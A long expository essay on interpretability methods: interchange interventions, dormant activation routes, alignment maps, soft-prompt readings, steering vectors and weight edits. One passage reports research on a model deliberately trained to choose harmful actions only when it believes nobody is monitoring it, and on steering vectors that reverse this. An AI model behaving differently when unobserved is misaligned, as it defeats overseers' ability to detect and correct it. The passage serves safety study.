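One objection to measuring the reduction in preference is that it can be large when nothing important has changed. If a swap lowers the probability of the correct name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the model's preference, measured in log-odds, has halved, but its answer is the same. The objection is fair, but GPT-2's preference was much stronger than in that example, favouring the correct name by about 33 to 1 on average. A 46.7% reduction lowers those odds to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect for one component when several share the signal.

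Their criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way only has to make the model produce one particular answer, so its success is weak evidence about how distributed alignment search performs when researchers use many examples and test on new ones.

Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap can produce the predicted output through a normally inactive route, and that training can find such a route even in a layer with random weights. They did not show that this happens often when researchers require high accuracy on new examples. Wu and colleagues showed that a direction can have a large disconnected part and still be correct, so the test for illusions is not reliable by itself. They did not settle how to rule out a misleading direction that has high accuracy, like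 the one in the toy network.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which appeared the same year. The original paper recommends using distributed alignment search in the residual stream, where no information at that token position can bypass the swap, and checking how the model writes and reads the resulting direction.

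### Harmless and harmful departures from normal activations

No input to the toy network produces the activation (3, 2, 1), because the first and third units are always equal and the second is always zero. Grant and colleagues found unnatural activations after several common interventions, and they distinguish harmless departures from "pernicious" ones. A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, like the 3 in the first unit, but it can be harmful if it activates a hidden route, like the 2 in the second.

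If an intervention works through a hidden route, that is a problem for the claim that it reveals the model's usual mechanism, but not for the claim that it can control the output.

Difference-of-means vectors can activate hidden routes too, even though they involve no training. Grant and colleagues show this with a small network that adds up three units and classifies the input as A if the total is above zero. They take two natural activations of each class, then add the difference between the class averages to the B activations:

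| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The vector changes the classification of both B activations to A. For the first, it relies entirely on the third unit, which is zero for all four natural activations. For the second, it uses a unit that natural A activations also use. Someone who looked only at the classifications would count both as successes.

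A hidden route can also change the network's output in ways that the original test does not reveal. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number that represents context. When the context is 0.5, the network still classifies the first edited activation as A. When it is 0.8, the network classifies the same activation as C, although a context of 0.8 would not produce C without the edit. A researcher would have to test every possible context to rule out such effects.

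Checking that an edit is small is not enough to detect these routes. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a swap along one direction is never larger than the full difference between the two activations, yet it can activate a dormant route. In the toy network, the misleading swap has length 2.8, while the two natural activations are 5.7 apart.

Grant and colleagues reduced the departures by adding a penalty to the training of distributed alignment search. It penalizes the distance between the swapped activation and the average of natural activations with the intended values. On Alpaca's price comparisons, a small penalty brought swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In an artificial task, directions that produced smaller departures also tended to work better on new classes.

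They caution that the penalty reduces the risk of hidden routes but does not eliminate it. An average of natural activations can itself be unnatural. In the table's network, for example, the average of the two A activations gives a total of zero, so the network would not classify it as A.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

The examples so far use straight directions. Distributed alignment search rotates an activation into new coordinates, swaps some of them and rotates back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if we replace the rotation with any reversible function, which they call an alignment map. They proved that some map will then make any algorithm for a task fit any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

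- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite, as texts do.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has places for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task correctly.

The proof works because an activation that differs for every input identifies the input. A flexible enough map can therefore compute the value that the algorithm's variable would have for that input, put it in one coordinate, and use the others to keep a record of the input. After a swap, the map can compute the algorithm's answer and produce an activation that makes the network give that answer. Because the map itself runs the algorithm, a perfect score gives no evidence about whether the network runs it too.

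The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They used the task with Mary and John and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The hypothesised algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks the right one. With flexible maps, this algorithm reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy in models of every size with random weights. These models cannot do the task, which violates the theorem's last assumption, so the theorem does not guarantee this result.

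Flexible maps can also erase findings about where a variable is. On the puzzle with two pairs of objects that Geiger and colleagues used, rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in the first, which suggested that the variables were easier to find in earlier layers. With flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer.

Even with the flexible maps, accuracy stayed at about 50%, which is chance, for the hypothesis that the network stores the identity of the first object. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps still being too small. In another experiment, a map trained on one set of names failed on sentences with new names. Testing on new names can therefore show that a map has only memorised its training examples, but it would not have shown that the direction in GPT-2 was misleading, because that direction also worked on new names.

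### Training makes simpler maps sufficient

The results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model are more encouraging. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly from the start of training, but one- and two-layer maps did so only later. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

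This suggests that training organises the information so that a simple map can find it. We may therefore learn something from the complexity of the map needed that we cannot learn from a perfect score. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, so even they may have learned part of the task.

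### Why linear maps are not a complete answer

Allowing only rotations avoids the theorem, because a rotation cannot identify the input and compute a new variable from it. But this restriction assumes that the model stores each variable in a flat subspace. A variable might instead be true when a two-number activation is far from the origin and false when it is close. No single direction holds that variable, so a search for one will miss it. If we allow curved maps in order to find such variables, we have no principled way to limit the maps before they become flexible enough to fit anything. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. The same problem came up in the dispute over flexible probes.

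It is unclear how much the linear assumption matters in practice. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear form, but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. This is only weak evidence that there are none, because researchers have mostly searched with linear tools.

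Linear maps can also find false variables. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of them link features that have no causal connection and make the combination behave like the variable in a hypothesis. In one case, a map more flexible than a rotation made the gender of a subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. But rotations alone failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible map, so we cannot avoid the problem simply by always using rotations.

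### Thousands of explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether the usual tests of an explanation would single out just one. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to calculate XOR. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", then see whether either holds.

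The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that give the right answers with everything else removed. They found 85 perfect circuits, and each had an average of 536 consistent ways to label its neurons as logical operations. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched either one under every interchange intervention. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

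These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But the two algorithms are competing explanations, and the strictest causal test could not distinguish between them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under matching interventions does not determine where the network represents each variable.

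The problem grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced that number, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

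These networks are very small, and nobody can search a language model exhaustively. Language models learn far more tasks than these networks, which might reduce the number of alternative explanations, but they also have many more neurons, which might increase it. Choosing the simplest explanation would not solve the problem either, because no single explanation was simplest in these experiments.

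Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several explanations may not matter if the aim is to predict or control a model. They read part of Wu and colleagues' reply this way, since directions from distributed alignment search are useful for both. But someone who wants to know which of two algorithms the model runs needs more evidence, because both may predict its behaviour equally well.

### What this means for trained vectors and ReFT

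Interchange interventions can activate a dormant route even though they must insert values from real inputs and use the same direction for many pairs of inputs. A trained steering vector has neither restriction, and we can calculate what difference this makes in the toy network.

Suppose we want a steering vector that raises the output by 4. The difference between the activations for 5 and 1 is (4, 0, 4). Adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives (5, 0, 5), the natural activation for 5, and the whole effect passes through the third unit.

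If we instead start from zero and use gradient descent, the vector grows in the direction that changes the output fastest, which is (0, 2, 1). Training ends at (0, 1.6, 0.8). The new activation is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is again 5, but the dormant unit now produces 80% of the change. The two vectors have the same effect on every input, so we can't distinguish them by testing behaviour. The trained vector is also less than a third as long, so it might seem more precise.

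Trained vectors in real models need not work like this. Meral and colleagues fitted vectors for image generation that seemed to use the same attention mechanism as the fine-tuned model. The evidence for this came from blocking that mechanism. Better images alone could not have shown that the vectors used it.

LoReFT has even more freedom, because W can read from one direction while R writes to another. To make the toy network double its input, LoReFT could set R to (0, 1, 0), W to (0.5, 0, 0) and b to zero. For an input of 3, this changes (3, 0, 3) to (3, 1.5, 3), and the output is 6. The edit reads from the first unit, which the original output ignores, and writes to the second, which was always zero. LoReFT could instead double the value in the third unit, and both solutions would score 100% on the new task.

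When LoReFT uses several directions, we also cannot interpret them one at a time, because rotating R, W and b together within the subspace leaves the edit unchanged. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that we cannot infer what individual directions mean from evidence for the subspace that contains them.

The earlier check for LoReFT reuses the trained directions for interchange interventions on the original model. It would expose the edit that doubles the input, because the second unit is always zero and swapping it does nothing. But the trained steering vector would pass, because swapping from 5 into 1 along the direction (0, 2, 1) adds exactly (0, 1.6, 0.8), which makes the output 5.

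We would find the problem only by looking at the units themselves and seeing that the second never becomes active unless we intervene. Makelov and colleagues looked for similar evidence in GPT-2 by tracing which attention heads write to their residual-stream direction and comparing that direction with the one that later heads read. This takes much more work than training a vector and requires some prior knowledge of the circuit.

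## Does a trained vector or prompt have one readable meaning?

Tracing a circuit is slow, and reading a trained vector directly as a word or concept would be much easier. Soft prompts look like the best candidates because their trained vectors sit at the input, where a model normally receives word vectors. To read a soft prompt, a researcher can replace each trained vector with the word whose vector is nearest.

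An early study, *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021), found that the five words nearest to a trained vector tended to have related meanings. When the vectors were trained on a set of questions, about a fifth of them on nature or science, words such as "science" and "technology" came up often. But the words did not form an instruction that anyone could follow.

### Prompts that spell out the wrong task

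In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed how misleading such a reading can be. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 on five classification tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, while also keeping each prompt close to the word vectors of a text they had chosen in advance. They used 62 texts, about half of them instructions for other tasks and the rest random sentences, including a line of computer code.

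Making a prompt resemble a chosen text hardly reduced its accuracy. On average, the prompt's nearest words overlapped with the text by 94%, and accuracy fell by less than 2% compared with unrestricted prompts of the same length. One prompt sorted news stories with 89% accuracy even though it read as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Prompts did no better when the text correctly described their task. They lost 1.6% of their accuracy on average, compared with 1.4% for prompts that had to resemble irrelevant text.

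Khashabi and colleagues explain this by noting that infinitely many vectors share the same nearest word, and small differences between them can have large effects after passing through many layers. They warn that a company could use a prompt that discriminates against some job applicants and reassure its customers by showing them the prompt's nearest words, which are harmless.

The experiment shows that misleading readings exist, but the researchers had to add a second training goal to produce them. Without that goal, the words nearest to the trained vectors usually form gibberish, and replacing the vectors with those words loses the whole improvement in performance, according to *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025).

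Nearest words are no more trustworthy in bigger models, at least within the GPT-2 family. Forcing a prompt's nearest words to spell out an unrelated text lowered accuracy by 1.2% in the smallest version and by only 0.2% in the largest (1.5 billion parameters). Later researchers had more success with larger models, but they used a different reading method.

### Asking the model for a description

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, ran soft prompts through Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and copied the activations into a second prompt. The second prompt listed descriptions of several other tasks and left a gap for the copied activations, and the model continued the list. For a sentiment task, one continuation was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The descriptions were generally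 more accurate for soft prompts that performed their task better.

The method also gave hints of how a prompt worked. In one data set about whether one sentence follows from another, certain words are misleading clues to the answer. When such a word appeared in the elicited description, the model's predictions tended to lean towards the answer associated with it. When no such word appeared, the predictions did not lean either way on average. This is a correlation, and Ramati and colleagues did not test whether changing the description would change the predictions. They also applied the method only to ordinary soft prompts, not to ones trained to resemble unrelated text.

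The copying gives nonsense for most of the 1,024 possible pairs of layers in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) therefore trained a second copy of the model to translate soft prompts into task descriptions. They then gave its descriptions of new tasks to the original model as ordinary prompts. On a measure of overlap with the correct answers, the descriptions scored 0.22 and the soft prompts about 0.7. The descriptions thus kept roughly 32% of the soft prompts' performance, compared with 13% for descriptions from the earlier method.

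The translator is probably not responsible for most of that loss. Correct, human-written instructions scored only about 0.2 on the translator's training tasks, so even a perfect description of the task would leave out most of what makes a soft prompt effective, such as the exact answer format or a way of solving the problem. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator can describe the task but not how the prompt helps the model solve it, because its training examples never included that.

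In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained the vector for one invented word in Gemma 3 4B and kept everything else frozen. When they used the word to request a kind of answer, Gemma responded with, for example, flattery or a single sentence. They then asked Gemma what the word meant, and tested its reply by putting it in the prompt in place of the word.

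Across seven invented words, using the word itself closed an average of 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples. A long description closed 83%, and the best single-word synonym closed 39%. Some synonyms made no sense to a human reader. For example, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. Yet asking for "a lack answer" shortened Gemma's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened replies from the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash.

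This substitution test is a good check on whether a description has the right effect, but a description can pass it without explaining what the vector does. For an invented word trained to produce incorrect answers, the description was an instruction to be unhelpful, break off sentences or write random characters. It contained nothing about factual errors, yet it raised the score for incorrect answers more than the invented word did.

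### Different vectors with the same effect

Steering vectors are harder to read because an activation in a middle layer does not stand for a single word. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that we cannot work out a vector's meaning from its effect either, because many different vectors have the same effect.

When we add a small vector v to an activation, the model's output scores change by approximately Jv. The matrix J records how sensitive each score is to each number in the activation. Suppose that another vector, v₀, has no effect on the scores, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

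J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

To first order, v plus any multiple of v₀ changes the output in the same way as v, so we cannot tell these infinitely many vectors apart by watching the output.

For example, suppose an activation has two numbers. The model's score for formal wording rises by 2 for each unit added to the first number and by 1 for each unit added to the second, so J = (2, 1). The vector v = (1, 0) raises the score by 2. The vector v₀ = (1, −2) doesn't change the score, because 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0. Subtracting v₀ from v gives (0, 2), which is perpendicular to v but also raises the score by 2. Subtracting v₀ from v three times gives (−2, 6), which raises the score by 2 even though it points partly in the opposite direction to v.

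However, J differs from prompt to prompt. If J is (1, 1) for a second prompt, v raises the score by 1 on that prompt, (0, 2) by 2 and (−2, 6) by 4. Only v = (1, 0) raises the score by 2 on the first prompt and by 1 on the second, so two prompts are enough to identify it. The ambiguity remains only if v₀ has no effect on any prompt, and Venkatesh and Kurapath do not show directly that such a vector exists in a real model.

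Instead, they estimate the number of such directions from the activations. Across 200 prompts, the activations varied appreciably along about 60 of 4,096 directions in Llama 3.1 8B, and along 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5 3B. They treat all the other directions as having no effect on the output. But in any model, 200 activations can vary along at most 199 directions, so if they recorded one activation per prompt, the number of directions with variation had to be low.

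A direction along which activations never vary can also have a large effect, as the dormant unit did in the previous section's toy network. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge they did not verify that the two kinds of direction coincide.

### Does the original vector do anything?

They also tested the idea on the behaviour of the same two models. For each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), they computed a difference-of-means vector v. They then added random vectors perpendicular to v and used classifiers to score the trait in the model's answers. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible.

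With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and the average for every trait was below 0.2. With 50 random vectors, three of the ten averages rose to between 0.24 and 0.29. v was also compared with a vector from a different method, the first principal component of the activations. The most striking pair was for sentiment in Llama, where the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54 but d was only 0.19.

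These results would be impressive if v clearly changed the traits. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that it does, but they show only a graph of trait scores at increasing steering strengths and give no effect size for v against the unsteered model. If v hardly changes a score, any other weak vector will look equivalent to it, so the two sentiment vectors may have similar effects because neither has much effect.

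The random vectors may also have been too small to matter, since each had a length of one regardless of how long v was. The differences they produced are about the size expected from chance, because two independent samples of 100 scores from the same population differ by an average d of about 0.11.

In another experiment, they made the added vector as long as v and measured the next-token scores directly. In Qwen, the formality vector moved these scores by a distance of 43.7, and the added vector then moved them by another 40.9. Across the five traits, the added vector's effect was 85–105% as large as v's in Qwen and 54–84% as large in Llama. These figures would be close to zero if most directions had no effect on the output.

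Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that adding a random vector to v changed the scores less than replacing v with a random vector. In Qwen, the first change was 0.67 to 0.73 times as large as the second. But replacing v also removes v's own effect. If two vectors have unrelated effects of equal size, swapping one for the other should change the scores √2 times as much as adding one, which makes the ratio 1/√2, or about 0.71. The Qwen results are therefore what we would expect if a random vector disturbed the output as much as v did.

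However, when they repeated the test on several sets of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which is far from negligible. They attribute this to more variable classifier scores, but d already divides by that variability.

The mathematical argument is still correct as a warning, but the experiments add little support. Cai and colleagues' eight perpendicular sets of vectors are stronger evidence, because all eight worked. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared difference-of-means vectors, which are computed without gradient descent, from seven types of prompt across 36 data sets. The vectors pointed in distinct directions but steered about equally well overall. Ambiguity about a single vector is a smaller problem than the ambiguity about whole mechanisms that Méloux and colleagues found in tiny networks.

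### Vectors trained on a single example

In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) trained each vector on a single prompt to make a chosen reply more or less likely. Some of the vectors also worked on many other prompts.

One test used a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. In fictional scenarios, it chose harmful actions only when the text implied that nobody was monitoring it. Dunefsky and Cohan trained each vector on a single prompt where the model behaved well. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, a post about the work, reports that adding the best vector reversed 93% of the model's good choices on test prompts, and subtracting it reversed 83% of the harmful ones. Adding it to harmful cases or subtracting it from good ones usually changed nothing,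 so the vector did more than disrupt the model's answers.

A vector's success depended heavily on the example it was trained on, both here and in tests on refusals. Vectors trained on different examples had very low cosine similarity with one another. Yet in the refusal tests, a mixture of two such vectors did no worse on the training objective than the vectors themselves. Similarly, in the two-number example, the midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 2) is (0.5, 1), which also raises the first prompt's score by 2.

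The vectors could have something in common despite their low similarity. Suppose each has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with some shared direction and is otherwise random. Two of these vectors would have a similarity of only about 0.09, but the average of 100 would have a similarity of about 0.95 with the shared direction. Averaging vectors from many examples could therefore reveal a common part that no single vector shows clearly.

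### Narrowing the choice

Agreement between training runs is useful evidence that the data and the training goal favour one vector, but runs can agree for reasons unrelated to how the model normally works. Wang and colleagues did not find such agreement in their function task.

In the two-number example, a strong enough penalty on vector size would make every run end near (0.8, 0.4), the shortest vector that raises the first prompt's score by 2. This vector is J multiplied by 0.4, so it points in the direction the output is most sensitive to, whether or not the model ever uses that direction. In the toy network, the same penalty selects the steering vector that works mainly through the dormant unit.

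Limiting a vector's length can still help in practice. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that their invented words often acquired unusually long vectors. When they trained with several phrasings of the request, a penalty that kept the lengths near 1 generally improved control slightly.

Testing new inputs is a better way to eliminate alternatives, as the second prompt did above. Measuring more of the output also helps. In Qwen, a random vector of the same length as v changed the next-token scores about as much as v did, so v and the combined vector are easy to tell apart by those scores, even if a formality classifier rates both the same.

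Another option is to multiply a vector by the model's output matrix and list the words whose scores rise most. This works best near the last layer, where little further processing can change the vector's effect. Sinii and colleagues read their last-layer vector as "To" this way and confirmed the reading with a test on the prompt. Without such a test, the list may be misleading. Khashabi and colleagues could make the words nearest to a soft prompt form almost any text, and they found those words with the same calculation, since GPT-2 uses one matrix for both input and output words. Some vectors, such as those that store more than a thousand tokens of a book, have no short reading.

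### Can ordinary text produce the same activations?

If a vector represents something the model normally computes, some input should produce activations similar to the steered ones without any intervention. In the toy network, both steering vectors raise the output by 4, but only the difference between natural activations passes this test. The trained vector fails because it activates the dormant unit. If we add it to the activation for 1, the steered output is 5, but the closest natural activation comes from the input 1.4, for which the network outputs 1.4.

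In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) tried a version of this on language models. Akar took a difference-of-means vector that makes a model answer in German and added it at the positions between the user's request and the reply. Akar then searched for 20 ordinary tokens that, placed after the request, would bring the activations at those positions as close as possible to the steered ones.

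Across four small models, the added tokens found by the search produced German answers to 87–100% of 30 English requests. Akar measured the vector's own effect at those positions only in Gemma 2 2B, where the vector succeeded 90% of the time and the tokens 87%. A single set of tokens trained on 20 requests also worked on 73–97% of new ones, depending on the model.

Akar also measured how each set of tokens changed Gemma's activations and used that change as a steering vector. At double strength, vectors from individual requests produced German 63% of the time, and their average did so 80%. The improvement from averaging fits the idea that different solutions share a common part.

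However, the tokens are mostly unreadable. When Akar had GPT-5.5 rewrite Gemma's shared tokens as fluent text halfway through the search, success on new requests rose from 73% to 97%. But the final activations were not noticeably closer to the target, so the rewritten text may have worked partly as a plain request for German.

Vectors trained without the restriction to real tokens reached the target more easily, but they could not be read. At a lower steering strength, 20 of these vectors produced German answers 97% of the time in Gemma, compared with 53% for real tokens. Replacing the vectors with their nearest words produced no German answers.

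The German vector was also an easy case, because Akar computed it from the activations of real German and English text. A vector trained by gradient descent would be a harder test. If a search worked for difference-of-means vectors but failed for a trained one, that would suggest the trained vector relies on activations the model does not normally reach.

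## What should decide whether a method studies a model or changes it?

Researchers do not agree on which methods to call steering and which to call fine-tuning. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) classes its own method, CLAS, as steering, but classes the LoRA and ReFT variants it compares with CLAS as fine-tuning. Yet all three make rank-one edits at every token and train on the same examples to predict the same text. CLAS differs in that it takes its steering direction from separate, labelled prompts, and training sets only how strongly to push along that direction in each context. That difference could be the dividing line, but there are several other candidates.

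### The number of parameters

The best argument for counting parameters is that a very small edit cannot hold much new information, so most of what it achieves must come from the frozen model. But we can't infer what an edit is for from its parameter count. An activation oracle, for example, is a language model trained to answer questions about activations that a researcher inserts into it. Researchers usually make one by training about 175 million LoRA parameters. The forum post *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles* describes making one with two steering vectors in each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, a total of 294,912 parameters. This oracle was nearly as accurate as the standard version on one test but clearly worse on another.

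These few numbers change the model because they enable it to do a new task, but that task is to help people study activations. By contrast, the rotation matrix that Wu and colleagues trained to interpret Alpaca was eight times as large as a LoReFT edit for a model of the same size.

### Weights or activations

Weights store what a model has learned, while activations exist only during a run. Editing activations leaves the stored weights unchanged, but it can have the same effect as editing them. For example, adding a steering vector at every token has exactly the same effect as changing a bias, which is one of the model's stored numbers. Ostermann and colleagues compare fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape and steering to altering a run's path through it, which is helpful but leaves out this equivalence.

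A method that turns steering vectors into weight changes makes the line harder still to draw. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, start with a difference-of-means vector v, computed from a model's own answers with and without some trait. They then change the weights of individual attention heads and neurons, without any gradient descent. Each component's weight matrix W receives a rank-one update:

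ΔW = λv̂k̂ᵀ

Here v̂ is v scaled to length one, so the edit can change the component's output only along v. The vector k̂ is Wᵀv scaled to length one. It makes the edit strongest on the inputs for which the component already writes most along v or against it. The strength λ depends on g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's output for an average input:

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

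The settings ρ and α determine the size of the edits and the number of components edited. A component with |g| below ρα is unchanged.

Suppose v̂ is (1, 0), ρ is 1 and α is 0.5. For a single neuron, W is the vector that the neuron adds to the output per unit of activation, and we assume its activation is positive on average. A neuron that writes (3, 4) has a g of 0.6, so λ is 0.2 and the neuron now writes (3.2, 4). A neuron that writes (−4, 3) has a g of −0.8, which means it opposes the trait. Its λ is −0.6 and its k̂ is −1, so it now writes (−3.4, 3) and opposes the trait less. A neuron that writes (0, 5) has a g of zero and does not change.

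Compared with the best steering method at the same level of general ability, these edits improved safety by 17.2% and truthfulness by 9.8% on average, and shortened reasoning by 12.2%. If methods are classified by where they make changes, these edits count as fine-tuning, even though they involved no training.

Sun and colleagues also treat the vector as a "diagnostic" signal about the model. Their best edits for safety and truthfulness fell mainly on a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning fell on neurons in many layers. They say this confirms that the model encodes these traits in different types of component. That conclusion is too strong, because they chose the edit budgets for heads and neurons by searching for the best score on the trait. The pattern therefore shows where this kind of edit works well. A component can also write along v on average without causing the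 behaviour.

### Reversibility

An experimenter needs to compare runs with and without an intervention, so it helps if the intervention can be removed completely. A steering vector can be, and so can a LoRA update that hasn't been merged into the weights. Ostermann and colleagues accordingly give steering, LoRA and soft prompts the same good rating for reversibility.

They rate full fine-tuning as hard to reverse, on the grounds that going back requires retraining. But anyone who kept a copy of the original weights can reload them, and anyone who kept the updates from Steer2Edit can subtract them. Reversibility is a practical advantage that depends mostly on what people have stored.

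### Gradient descent and the training goal

Gradient descent warrants suspicion because it will use anything that improves the output, including routes that the model never uses on its own. Subtracting one average activation from another involves no such search, although the resulting vector can still activate a dormant route by accident. But classifying methods by whether they involve training would count Steer2Edit, which involves none, as study, and distributed alignment search as fine-tuning, even though its purpose is to explain the model.

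The goal of training separates the examples better. Distributed alignment search trains towards the predictions of a hypothesis, which can fail, while LoReFT trains towards correct answers. I would choose this as a simple rule, except that it overlooks a third possibility, where researchers raise an ordinary score to learn what it rewards.

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, do this with a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder converts an activation x into a much longer list of numbers f, then tries to rebuild x from it:

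f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation x̂ and large values in f, so most entries in f end up at zero. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of W₂ is its direction in activation space. Researchers label features by looking at the text that activates them, such as code or flattery.

Ferrao and colleagues froze two Gemma models and their sparse autoencoders. In one layer of each model, they trained an adapter that strengthens or weakens the autoencoder's features depending on the activation. They trained it on pairs of answers, one of which had been rated better, as in ordinary preference training. Because the adapter can act only through labelled features, they could see which ones it relied on.

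In the smaller model, the adapter lowered the training loss from 6.99 to 2.58. When Ferrao and colleagues switched off the adapter's changes to style and formatting features, the loss rose to 5.12. When they switched off its changes to features such as honesty and safety, the loss rose only to 2.63. The difference was smaller in the larger model, where the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style changes and to 2.67 without the honesty and safety changes. They conclude that preference training rewards presentation more than honesty.

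This explains the adapter convincingly, but preference training in general less so. In the larger model, the adapter reached a lower loss than full fine-tuning, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 76% to zero, while the fully fine-tuned model scored 78%. The adapter evidently met the training goal in a different way. The two methods had more similar effects in the smaller model, where full fine-tuning also destroyed most of the mathematical ability.

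The labels add further uncertainty because a language model sorted the features into categories, and its agreement with human judgement was moderate. Ferrao and colleagues also acknowledge that some features may be artefacts of the sparse autoencoder. Still, their method's training goal makes it a form of fine-tuning, its purpose is to study fine-tuning, and it is useful for both.

### The source of the inserted values

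An interchange intervention inserts a value that the model produced on a real input, while LoReFT can insert any value that training finds. This difference is the most useful criterion so far for judging evidence, because values the model has produced are less likely to put it in a state it never reaches without intervention.

*Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) restricts its interventions more than most steering research does, allowing them only to multiply activation vectors that the model has already produced. The aim is to change a model's completion of "Rome is in" from "France" to "Italy". The paper argues that we must be able to intervene successfully on a model before we can interpret it. That may be right, but a successful intervention is not enough, because multiplying a natural activation by a large number can make it unnatural, and two natural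 values can form an unnatural combination.

The criterion is also a poor guide to a method's purpose. Steer2Edit measures its direction on the model's own answers, then uses it to alter the model permanently. The insecure-code vector that Cao and colleagues added to an original model was also measured, but partly on an already fine-tuned model.

### The use of the result

Ostermann and colleagues avoid these difficulties by defining adaptation by its function, as "any systematic method that reliably modifies model behavior to meet new requirements". Whether the method changes weights, inputs or activations is secondary. Under this definition, using a steering vector to make a model more truthful is adaptation, though the same vector could serve as an experiment when used to test a hypothesis.

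They compare methods on eight criteria. The table gives their ratings for three kinds of method. A plus means that studies commonly demonstrate the property, a minus that they report a limitation, and a zero that the evidence is mixed or sparse.

| Criterion | Optimised steering, including ReFT | LoRA | Soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | + | + | + |
| Generalisation | + | + | + |
| Specificity | + | 0 | 0 |
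| Compute efficiency | 0 | + | + |
| Data efficiency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Composability | 0 | + | + |
| Usability | 0 | − | − |
| Reversibility | + | + | + |

LoRA and soft prompts have identical ratings, although they act on a model in very different ways. This is reasonable in a guide for people choosing a tool, but we cannot infer how a method works from its ratings.

Some of the ratings are also doubtful. The evidence for optimised steering comes almost entirely from *ReFT*. Optimised steering gets a plus for reliability because of that paper's results on commonsense and instruction-following, but LoReFT later made most of the models that Liang and colleagues tested worse at mathematics. Its lower rating for compute efficiency is odd, because according to the explanation, training takes about as much compute as it does for methods such as LoRA. LoRA gets a plus for composability because people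 can combine separately trained updates, yet according to the main text, combining them cleanly "remains challenging".

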